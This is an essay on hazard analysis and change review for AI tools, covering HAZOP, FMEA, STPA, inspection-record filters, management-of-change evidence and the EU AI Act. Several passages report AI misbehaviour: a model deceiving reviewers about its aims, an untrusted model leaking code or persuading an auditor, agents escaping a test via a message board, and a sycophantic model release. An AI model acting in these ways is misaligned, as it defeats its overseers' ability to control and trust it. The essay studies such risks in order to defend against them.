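ICI, a British chemical company, developed HAZOP for chemical plants in the early 1970s, according to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018). A team divides a process into parts, takes a property of each part, such as flow, and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late". For a valve, "more flow" prompts the team to ask what could cause too much flow, what harm would follow and what would prevent it. For the sorting tool, the team could apply the guide words to its flags:

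| Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | One site's records produce no flags | The site changed its file format | Inspectors assume the site has no defects |
| More | The tool flags 400 records instead of 68 | The supplier made it more sensitive | Inspectors skim them |
| Less | The tool flags only 20 | Retraining on newer records | Nobody reads some of the defective records |
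| Late | Flags arrive after planners have fixed the work for the next shutdown | The tool runs once a month | A defective pipe stays in service until the shutdown after that |
| Other than | A flag names the wrong pipe | Two databases number pipes differently | Workers repair a sound pipe |

HAZOP is good at finding departures from a clear intention. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that the method assumes a problem can arise only from some deviation from the design. But the filter misses 2.9 defects a month when everything works as the plant intended. A team that asked only about deviations could fill in the whole table without noticing these missed defects.

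HAZOP also needs a well-defined subject, because its results are questionable when the boundary of the study is too wide or vague (*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, 2016). *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with general-purpose AI. Engineers can say what counts as a deviation in a conventional system because its job is narrow, but extending this to a general-purpose model will take more research. HAZOP therefore suits the sorting tool better than a chatbot that employees use for whatever they like.

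*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses guide words to test decision-makers. A decision-maker has 90 minutes, without automated help, to apply words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed" and find objections that nobody has recorded. In another exercise, the decision-maker looks for two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis.

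### Failure modes and effects analysis

FMEA starts with the components. For each one, engineers list the ways it can fail, the causes, the effects on the whole system and the measures that would prevent or limit them. A common extension ranks the failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect.

The sorting tool's software for reading scanned forms might misread a wall thickness of 3.1 millimetres as 8.1 because the scan is faint. The pipe would look healthy, so the tool would not flag the record. But the pipe would appear thicker than at its last inspection, which is impossible unless someone has replaced it. A simple program could send every such record to a person. FMEA works best on specific faults like this one, which are easy to check for.

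A hazard analysis is less useful when the failure it describes is very broad. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which the component is the training that aligns a model with human intentions. The failure is that the model deceives its reviewers about its aims, and the chance of detecting this is extremely low. The danger may be real, but the entry gives an engineer little to test or repair.

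FMEA also tends to overlook harm that arises from interactions between components. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current and a technician follows it, although no single part appears to have failed. They extend FMEA to cover an AI agent's working loop, its conduct and its interactions with other agents. They also want organisations to document every change of model, prompt or tool and retest whatever it affects, which is in effect management of change (MOC) for AI.

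### Correlated errors and growing trust

Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that share a model, because such agents tend to fail together. The second reader's figure of 0.1 relies on such a multiplication. If the tool learned from the inspectors' past decisions, it may miss the same things they missed, and a faint scan is hard for both to read. For much the same reason, McDermid and colleagues expect two models trained on the same data to have similar limitations.

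Suppose the tool still misses one defect in 20 overall, but 40 per cent of those that inspectors miss. The table compares this case with one where the tool's errors are independent of the inspectors' and one where a supplier's update makes the tool worse.

| Situation | Missed with a filter | Missed with a second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| The tool misses 40% of what inspectors miss | 2.2 | 0.8 |
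| An update cuts the tool's catch rate to 80%, with independent errors | 5.6 | 0.4 |

A second reader is much less valuable if it tends to miss the same defects as the inspectors, but it cannot be worse than having no tool. If the one defect that the tool misses each month is always among the two that inspectors miss, one defect escapes instead of two. A tool used as a filter is much more vulnerable to a bad update, because nobody reads the records it wrongly leaves out.

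Correlated errors are also hard to detect. With independent errors, the plant could estimate the total number of defects from the overlap between the two readers, as ecologists estimate animal populations by marking and recapturing animals. Inspectors find 18 defects, the tool finds 19 and the overlap is 17.1, so the formula gives the correct total, 18 × 19 ÷ 17.1 = 20. In the correlated case the overlap is 17.8, and the same formula gives 19.2. The two have already found 19.2 defects between them, so it would look as though none had escaped.

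Growing trust in the tool can do more damage than correlation. Inspectors who read all 932 unflagged records each month find about one defect, so they might understandably begin to skim. If they missed half the defects in those records, 0.5 a month would escape instead of 0.1. If they stopped reading those records and read each flagged record only once, the plant would be using the tool as a filter and missing 2.9 defects a month, although nobody had decided to make that change.

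Telling people to stay alert while they use an automated system may not work. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a 2016 crash in Florida that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot. American investigators found that the car's design let the driver rely too much on the automation and stop paying attention for long periods, despite the manufacturer's warnings.

The same problem can affect the hazard analysis itself if an AI tool drafts it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models an engineer who would find 85 per cent of the hazards alone and an AI tool that would find 65 per cent. If the engineer only reviews the tool's draft, the two together find 68 per cent. The engineer spends most of the time checking the hazards in the draft, doubts any that the tool did not mention, and has less time because managers expect the draft to speed up the work. If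 the engineer finishes an independent analysis first and then uses the tool to look for gaps, the two find 90 per cent.

Siddique chose these values for illustration rather than measuring them. With the same starting figures, the AI draft does harm whenever the engineer keeps less than about 67 per cent of their usual ability to find what the tool missed. A better tool would lower that threshold, and one that found 85 per cent by itself could not do harm in this model. The order of work still matters, because using the tool second preserves more of the engineer's judgement.

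### STPA

STPA maps who or what controls each part of a system. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed it, argued that accidents in complex systems often happen while every component works as designed. One of Leveson's lessons, which Dobbe applies to AI, is that "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps:

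1. List the losses that nobody would accept, and the hazards, which here means states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it could create a hazard by being absent, by being given, by coming at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by lasting too long or too short a time. These are unsafe control actions.
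4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen, and set requirements to prevent it.

For the sorting tool, the loss is an injury from a burst pipe, and the hazard is a defective pipe that stays in service without an inspector knowing. The control structure includes the inspectors, the planner who schedules repairs, the manager who assigns staff, the tool, and its supplier.

When the plant uses the tool as a filter, it becomes a controller, because it determines what people read. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes the same shift in a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The system is nominally advisory, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires doctors to use it. A test of the model alone could show acceptable accuracy and still miss the harm caused when a doctor trusts its alerts too much.

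The table applies the third step to two commands at the plant.

| | The tool sends a record to an inspector | The manager assigns inspectors to read unflagged records |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | A record that shows a defect stays unflagged | Nobody reads those records |
| Given, but harmful | So many sound records arrive that inspectors skim them all | Inspectors see the tool's verdict first and tend to agree |
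| Wrong time or order | The flag arrives after planners have fixed the repairs | Reading starts months after the tool does |
| Wrong duration | The record leaves the queue after 30 days, unread | Reading stops at the end of a three-month trial |

None of the manager's unsafe actions involves a fault in the tool, so an FMEA of its components would probably miss them. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from cars in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. They rated the unintended activation of hands-off driving in the category with no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Yet if the software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go of the wheel just when the car needs steering, even though nothing has broken. It is tempting to exempt any AI tool from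 special safety requirements for the same reason when a person is nominally in charge of it.

### What STPA found at AI companies

Mylius applied STPA to a scenario from an earlier paper, in which a language model of unknown trustworthiness does research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. Mylius listed six kinds of loss and 18 hazards, then traced one hazard in detail through four unsafe control actions. Some causes were technical, such as a safeguard that fails because of a bug and nobody checks whether it worked. Others were human or organisational. Staff might delay a shutdown because of commercial pressure, or lack the authority to insist on one, and the model might persuade a human auditor to approve something suspicious.

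The earlier paper had sketched an argument that such a system was safe, and the analysis made explicit several factors that this argument would need to cover. This is useful evidence that STPA can widen a review, but weaker evidence that it is better than other methods, because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and Mylius did not try another method on the same scenario. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. He did not examine a real system, and he recommends a pilot inside an AI company.

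Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent in a generic AI company. They set HAZOP aside because it assumes well-defined steps with a clear design intent, and FMEA because it concentrates on individual components. STPA drew attention to correct decisions made too late, such as stopping an agent only after it has done harm.

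Another of their methods, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variations in work combine. Using it suggested that safeguards can weaken together as permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and reviewers face more work in the same hours. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all respond to the same pressure for productivity. Reviewers may also read the agent's explanation alongside its code and then look for confirmation of the explanation. The manager's command in the table has the same weakness when inspectors see the tool's verdict first.

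Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of this happens in practice. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw a different diagram and find different hazards. STPA also does not estimate how likely a hazard is. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems trained by reinforcement learning, describes STPA as a worst-case method. The plant would therefore still need the arithmetic about missed defects to decide which unsafe actions matter most.

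### Can anyone list the failures of an AI tool in advance?

A sceptic could object that an AI model can fail in more ways than anyone can list, and attempts to list them partly support this. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) compiled causes of failure such as biased training data and poor design choices in *AI Hazard Management*, but called this an initial list that mainly covered one kind of model. Siddique argues that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has found every failure.

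STPA partly avoids the problem because it lists commands instead of causes. The sorting tool might miss a defect because of a faint scan, a strange abbreviation or something nobody has imagined, but the result is the same: the record does not reach an inspector. If people read every record anyway, they may catch the defect whatever the cause. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds this kind of listing into STPA drafted by language models. For every command, the software creates four spaces, one for each type of unsafe action, and the model must fill each space or explain why it does not apply. The two commands at the plant would produce eight spaces.

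Such a list is complete only for the commands in the diagram. If analysts leave the supplier out of the diagram, they will not ask about its updates. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 communicated through a message board that would not have been in a diagram of the intended system.

The remedy is to narrow what the tool can do until the diagram is realistic. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) analysed a calendar agent that could only list events, change them and send email. In their example, the agent moves a meeting because of a clash and reveals the user's medical appointment to the user's colleagues. To prevent this, they proposed a rule under which software outside the model would block emails that share one person's private details with another without permission. An automated search of a formal model of the system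 found leaks only when such rules were absent. The guarantee depends on private data being labelled correctly, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software for real agents.

The objection is therefore much stronger against a general assistant with access to email, files and payments than against a tool that sorts records. When analysts can't list everything a tool might do, they have good reason to restrict its permissions before anyone uses it.

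### Safeguards and limits for the sorting tool

The analysis of the sorting tool would lead to requirements like these:

1. For pipes and vessels whose failure could injure someone, inspectors read every record and enter their own verdict before they see the tool's.
2. The plant uses the tool as a filter only for low-hazard equipment, such as drains. If 600 of the 1,000 records were of this kind, it would still save more than half the reading.
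3. The tool can flag a record but can't close, delete or postpone one. Separate software checks each day that as many records come out as went in.
4. A flagged record that nobody has read within five days goes to a supervisor.
5. Before each update, the plant tests the new version on 200 past defects, including some that inspectors originally missed. At a catch rate of 95 per cent it should miss about 10, and at 80 per cent about 40.
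6. A supervisor regularly adds copies of known defective records to the unflagged ones, to see whether inspectors are still reading carefully.
7. A named person can suspend the tool and return to full reading without asking the department that bought it.

The planted records are necessary because random checks would find very few missed defects. In the original example, rereading a tenth of the 932 unflagged records would turn up about one a year. The catch rate could fall for a long time without anyone noticing, because the results would still look reassuring.

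The last requirement also limits how many inspectors the plant can let go. If it keeps only enough people to read the flagged records, it will have too few to read all the records when it switches off a faulty tool.

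## What review costs and how well it works

The safeguards for the sorting tool would take a good deal of inspectors' time. A manager who has to pay for them, or for any other safety review, will want to know what reviews cost and whether they prevent accidents. OSHA's published cost estimate covers only paperwork.

### OSHA's estimate

OSHA's *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* (2026) assumes that management of change (MOC) takes a small site 18.3 hours a year. An engineer works 6 of those hours and production workers the other 12.3, at a cost of about $880. For a large site, OSHA triples the figure to 54.9 hours for each covered process. Large sites have 1.5 covered processes on average, so a typical one would spend about 82 hours a year.

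This adds up to about 565,000 hours a year, excluding three states that had similar rules before OSHA did. The Department of Labor's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2026) puts all the paperwork under the process safety management (PSM) standard at 2,269,066 hours, so MOC accounts for about a quarter.

The 82-hour estimate covers writing the MOC procedure and updating the plant's safety information and operating procedures after a change. It leaves out the work required by paragraph (l)(2), such as establishing a change's technical basis and its effect on safety, and the training of affected workers under (l)(3). It also doesn't vary with the number of changes a site makes, so at a large site with 200 changes a year it would allow about 25 minutes per change. The full MOC process almost certainly takes much more time.

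OSHA carried these assumptions over from the original rule, and industry has challenged similar ones. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, surveyed 18 member companies about their hazard analyses. The companies spent an average of 104 hours just preparing the documents for their most complex processes, while OSHA allows 50 hours of an engineer's time for the whole five-yearly update. OSHA kept its figure because it wants an average for all covered sites, and the council's members may not be typical. That is fair, but a large plant that based its budget on OSHA's MOC figure would probably set aside too little.

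### How well MOC performs

Olsen (2021), a consulting engineer, argues in *Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment for Smaller Changes* that reviews of small changes are often too shallow. Olsen partly blames the wording of the American rule, which covers hazard analysis and MOC in separate paragraphs and may lead companies to think that a small change needs no formal analysis. Olsen would use the same method for every process change and vary only the size of the team and the length of the study. A HAZOP of a single component may take less than an hour or two. This is a practitioner's advice rather than a measured result, but it fits Flixborough, where a short check of one pipe would have been enough.

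Some employers finish the review after they have made the change. At Texas City, contractors moved into the double-wide trailer before anyone had approved it. A late review can still find a hazard, but by then the company has spent the money and the reviewer has to argue for undoing finished work.

Backlogs can grow quickly, and they make late reviews more tempting. Suppose a team can review ten changes a week and requests arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from request to decision, in weeks, is 1 ÷ (10 − requests per week). People wait half a week when there are eight requests a week, one week when there are nine, and two weeks when there are 9.5. A team that is just coping could fall badly behind if AI tools helped other departments propose even slightly more changes.

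Poorly controlled changes kept causing accidents after the industry understood the need for MOC. Turney cites accidents at two British refineries, Milford Haven in 1994 and Humberside in 2001. Such cases show that MOC can fail, but not how many accidents it has prevented.

None of these sources compares accident rates at plants with good and poor MOC, so none shows that better MOC causes fewer accidents. Such a comparison would be hard to make. Suppose a plant with poor MOC has a serious accident once in 1,000 years of operation, and a plant with good MOC once in 2,000. Researchers who followed 500 plants of each kind for five years would expect 2.5 accidents at the plants with poor MOC and 1.25 at the others, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Plants with good MOC probably also have better maintenance and more experienced managers, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of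 the reviews.

In February 2026, the EPA proposed loosening its accident-prevention rule, partly on the grounds that there was no specific data showing that some current requirements reduce releases. This argument concerns the EPA's own rule and is not a finding about MOC. It also treats missing evidence as a reason to remove a safeguard, but accidents are rare, so the evidence would be thin even if the safeguard worked.

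### Evidence from software

Software teams make far more changes than chemical plants do, so their failures are easier to count. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reviewed over a million technology changes that firms made in 2019. Only 1.6 per cent caused an incident, but the rate for major changes was 3.8 per cent, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Many of these firms had a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes before they go live. The boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that at some firms the board had not rejected any. A board with a high approval rate may still be useful, since teams may improve a proposal because they know the board will read it. But a board that never rejects a change is probably coordinating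 changes more than checking them, as the FCA also suspected.

Other findings in the review support governance. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had a lower proportion of incidents from changes. Most firms also lacked a complete view of changes made by outside suppliers, which may include updates to AI models.

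The strongest evidence against formal approval comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) found that respondents whose teams needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group than those whose teams did not. It found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up their work and release it in large batches, which are more likely to go wrong.

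By 2019 the programme had run for six years and drawn on data from more than 31,000 professionals, according to *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019). But a survey can't easily separate cause from effect. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so the poor performance may come first. Performance here also includes speed, and waiting for a board slows any team, so part of the 2.6 figure follows from the definition. Finding no evidence that approval reduces failures is also weaker than finding evidence that it makes no difference.

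DORA still recommends that a colleague on the same team review every change, backed by automated tests and close monitoring. Amazon made similar peer review mandatory after its December outage. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises teams to flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny and warns against treating all changes equally. *The New Change Management*, which draws on a separate survey by the research firm Forrester, reports that effective change management correlates strongly with more reliable services, but that sending every change to a board does not. The evidence is therefore mostly against giving every change the same heavy review.

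### What AI-assisted coding adds

In 2025 DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90 per cent of whom used AI at work. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) found that teams that used more AI delivered more software but had less stable releases. They argue that AI increases the number of changes, which causes instability where automated testing and other controls are weak.

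These are also correlations from a survey, and AI coding tools have changed considerably since. DORA measured outcomes differently in 2024, so TechTarget's report of better results in 2025 does not establish a trend. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) is more pessimistic. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, found that volume was up and quality down at every later stage of development, and that the gap widened as companies used more AI. Faros says this challenges DORA's view that good engineering practices protect a team. DORA and Faros disagree about the remedy, but both describe more changes arriving than existing checks can handle, which in the queueing example would mean much longer waits.

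### Physical and clinical harm

A team that releases a faulty web page can often restore the old version within minutes. DORA's approach accepts that some bad changes will get through and relies on finding and reversing them quickly. But nobody can reverse an explosion or a dose that a nurse has already given. Some effects of faulty software also remain after it is fixed. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but that could not undo any decisions people had made on the sycophantic version's advice.

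Quick detection is also less likely in a plant, where the first sign that an inspection interval was too long may be a leak.

Another difficulty is that DORA measures how often changes fail, not how badly. At the FCA's rate of 1.6 per cent, a firm that makes 10,000 changes a year would have about 160 incidents. A board that prevented one catastrophe a year would reduce the count to 159, a difference too small for a survey to detect. That may not matter much for a bank's website, but the main purpose of MOC is to prevent rare catastrophes.

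DORA's criticism of boards partly applies to plants. It warns that people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do, and a plant committee that approves 40 forms in an afternoon has the same problem. Yet the people who planned the fatal job at Anacortes knew the drum best but lacked an engineer. A plant needs people close to the work and at least one specialist from outside it. This requires less than a standing board but more than review by a teammate, who may share the same blind spot.

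### The cost of waiting

OSHA's estimate omits the time lost to delay. If an AI scribe saves each clinician an hour a day, a hospital trust with 500 clinicians loses 10,000 hours of savings during a review of 20 working days.

Waiting can also reduce safety. If the plant wants the sorting tool as a second check on its inspectors, then during review it misses 1.9 defects a month that the tool would have caught. If it wants the tool as a filter, each month of delay prevents 0.9 missed defects. The plant could start using the tool as a second check after a short review and study the filter for longer. It would get most of the safety benefit early and postpone only the saving in labour.

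### Urgent patches and the outages of November 2026

A security patch repairs a flaw in software that attackers could use to break in. Testing it first reduces the chance that it will cause an outage, but leaves the flaw open for longer. Suppose that an outage would cost $1 million and a break-in $20 million, and that two days of testing would cut the chance of an outage from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The tests are then worth $40,000. How much the delay costs depends on the attackers:

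| Chance of a break-in per day | Expected cost of two days' delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $4,000 | Test first |
| 0.1% | $40,000 | Equal |
| 1% | About $400,000 | Patch now |

A fixed waiting period for every patch would therefore be wrong much of the time.

In November 2026 a series of outages in the United States drew attention to the risk of haste. Tangermann (2026), in *The NSA's Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information*, lists failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and several major banks. On 17 November an internal network at the National Security Agency also went down. Employees use the network to share classified information, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Outlook India's *'When You're Big And Powerful, Things Happen'* (2026) reports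 that officials linked the outage to a software patch and did not suspect a cyberattack.

The Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, and that the rush could cause faults. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a similar warning from former security officials. *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain 'resilient'* (Parks, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, expected more disruption from updates to AI models and computing.

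Microsoft and the aviation agency said that AI had nothing to do with their outages. The homeland security secretary suggested otherwise but cited only an unnamed contact in the industry, so it would be a mistake to blame the whole series on hurried patching. The NSA case is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the agency should have waited, because that depends on how likely an attack was in the meantime, and officials have not published that likelihood.

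An emergency procedure can reduce both risks. For instance, a second person checks the patch, someone confirms that the team can remove it, and the team then installs it on a few machines before the rest. The full review follows within a few days, on a date set in advance. OSHA's rule is stricter. It has no exception for emergencies, so a covered plant must complete the steps in paragraph (l)(2) even before an urgent change.

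In the FCA's data, 1.5 per cent of emergency changes were followed by incidents, a rate no worse than for other changes. The FCA suggested that people may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident may already be open. If one was already open, some new faults may have been recorded under it instead of being counted separately. The figure therefore gives little support to skipping checks, but it suggests that a fast route need not be reckless.

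### Graded review

Both the cost of delay and the software evidence favour graded review, in which the depth of a review depends on the harm that a change could do. An organisation might grade AI tools like this:

| Worst plausible result | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | A chatbot that drafts the staff newsletter | An entry in a register |
| Lost money or service, which staff can restore | A coding tool that can alter a shopping site | A colleague's approval, automated tests and a rehearsed way to undo the change |
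| Injury, if a person's check also fails | An AI scribe whose notes a clinician reads | A short hazard analysis that includes a user, then a limited trial |
| Death or irreversible harm, with no independent check | A filter that decides which pipe records anyone reads | A full hazard analysis and approval from outside the department |

The scheme would leave specialists more time for the last two rows. But its first column has a serious weakness, because it requires someone to predict the result of a review that has not happened. Olsen warns against screening questions such as whether a change could introduce hazards, because the analysis is meant to find that out. Factual questions are safer, such as whether the tool decides which records people see or whether it can send commands to equipment. A requester can still lie, but is less likely to give a wrong answer by mistake.

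People also have a reason to aim for a low grade. If the top grade means a six-week wait and the bottom one means a day, a manager with a deadline will look for a description that fits the bottom one. An inaccurate title may be enough to let a change "fly under the radar", in Olsen's words. A department might also split a project into three requests that each look small. The first would let the software suggest decisions, the second would let staff approve them in batches, and the third would remove the approval step.

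Olsen recommends listing every change in a project with the reason for it, and letting only a member of the process safety group approve the screening form. Someone from another department should not approve it, even if they are trained in process safety. For a project in stages, the approver should also compare each new request with the arrangement that the last full review covered.

Rechecking a random sample of low-graded changes can easily miss the ones that were graded too low. If 10 of 950 low-graded changes belong in the top grade, a random sample of 48 has only about a 40 per cent chance of including any of them. Reviewers would do better to check every low-graded change that touches a safeguard and sample the rest.

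Shortening the wait for a full review would reduce the motive to understate a change's risk, because a manager who expects a decision within a week has much less to gain from calling a dangerous change a small one. DORA found that respondents who clearly understood their approval process, and trusted it to give a timely answer, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group, though this is another correlation.

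## Legal tests that decide whether an AI tool is reviewed

An organisation can grade its own AI tools however it likes, but some tools also fall under a rule that requires a review. Each rule needs a test for which tools it covers, and the test's wording affects how easily a tool sold as a time-saver can avoid review. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed test. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

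### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The AI Act puts heavy duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

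The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that this list is exhaustive. Under critical infrastructure, it includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical plants. A tool that sorts inspection records could therefore be high-risk at a gas supplier but would not be on the list at a chemical plant, even though a burst pipe could kill people at either.

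Whether a use is on the list depends on the system's "intended purpose". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The supplier's description is therefore part of the legal test, as it is for AI scribes under British device law.

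A provider can't avoid the high-risk classification just by having a person approve each output, because there is no "human-in-the-loop exemption" (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026).

### The Article 6(3) exemptions

A system with a listed use is still exempt if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3):

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
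2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by making a finished assessment clearer. A tool that proposes a substantially different result does not qualify.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review.
4. It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files before someone assesses them.

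None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it doesn't have to involve a judgement or a prediction.

Suppose a company receives 500 applications for a job. One tool ranks the applicants, and recruiters read only the top 20. Another converts every application to the same file format and layout. Both save time, but the draft guidelines treat them very differently:

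| Test | Tool that ranks applicants | Tool that reformats their files |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task? | No, because a ranking is a value judgement | Yes |
| Improves completed human work? | No, because recruiters have not assessed anyone yet | No, for the same reason |
| Preparatory task? | No, because it shapes the shortlist | Yes, if it does not evaluate anyone |
| Profiling? | Yes, because it evaluates people's suitability | No |
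| Result | High-risk | Exempt |

Saying that the ranking tool "cuts reading by 96 per cent" would be accurate but would not make it exempt. The supplier also has to tell customers that the tool ranks applicants, and that puts it on the list. Under the Commission's draft, such a tool is high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking.

The exemption for the reformatting tool is reasonable, but it depends on the type of task, not on how well the tool performs it. Suppose the tool can't read applications laid out in two columns and leaves the work history blank for 25 of the 500 people. Recruiters might reject all 25 without knowing that the tool caused the gaps. An authority could argue that the tool therefore materially influences hiring, which an exempt system must not do. But the provider assesses the tool by its intended purpose, which doesn't include losing work histories. Once a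 system meets one of the four conditions, the draft requires no separate assessment of its risk.

A provider might also try to split a ranking system into small parts that each look procedural. The draft guards against this by treating parts that together influence a decision as one system. This rule is harder to apply when two companies sell the parts and an employer connects them.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies. Before selling the system, it must record the intended purpose, why the use is on the list, which condition it relies on and why, and why the system does not profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the record and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Act's record-keeping requirement is stricter than OSHA's rule, which lets a plant treat a part as a replacement in kind without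 recording why.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amendments began as the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed in November 2025. The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for safety components of products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

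A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of a ranking tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption gives providers a reason to launch early and to describe later updates as insignificant. It also means that a significant design change can bring an old system under review for the first time.

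The Commission had proposed to abolish the registration of exempted systems, but Parliament and the Council kept it and shortened the entry. Providers must still register the system's purpose and the exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons or name the countries where they sell the system. A rejected applicant could find out that a company had called its tool "preparatory", but not why. The provider keeps the reasons in its own record, which authorities can request.

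Under another amendment, Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of matters such as "performance optimisation", "service efficiency" or convenience. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

Suppose a gas supplier buys a scheduling tool to save its planners six hours a week. The tool's stated purpose is to save time, not to prevent accidents, so the provider might rely on Article 6(1a). But if a fault could make the tool postpone the inspection of a corroded pipe, Article 6(1b) should apply. The provider could reply that a planner would notice the error, so the fault would not endanger anyone. Concluding that the tool is not a safety component takes it off the Annex III list, so the provider does not have to register it, whereas it would have to register a tool exempted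 under Article 6(3).

Article 6(1b) is a useful safeguard against framing tools as efficiency upgrades, but it covers only failures and malfunctions. Using the tool that sorts inspection records as a filter made the plant miss more defects, even though the tool flagged 95 per cent of defects, as advertised. A regulator could call each missed defect a failure, but a provider that had promised 95 per cent would have a good argument against that.

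### Substantial modification and deployers' duties

Once a high-risk system is on the market, a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Providers can therefore retrain a learning system without a new assessment if they describe the planned retraining and its limits in the original one.

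The provider of a recruitment tool carries out the original assessment itself and then judges whether a later change is substantial. If an independent assessment body has certified a system, the provider must tell that body about any intended change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems currently come under such bodies. For the other uses, the provider may be the only one to check whether an update it calls "faster and more accurate" is also a substantial modification.

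An organisation that uses a high-risk system, called a deployer, has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. These are mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers. A private company that uses AI to rank job applicants usually doesn't have to make this assessment. The NHS standard DCB0160 requires a deployer to write a safety case for its own setting, but neither article does.

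However, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one or turns another system to a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A recruiter who asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank 500 applicants may therefore have made their employer a provider. The employer may not know this, because nobody bought anything. The original provider must normally give the new one technical documents and help, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer could have all the duties of a provider without much of the information it needs to fulfil them.

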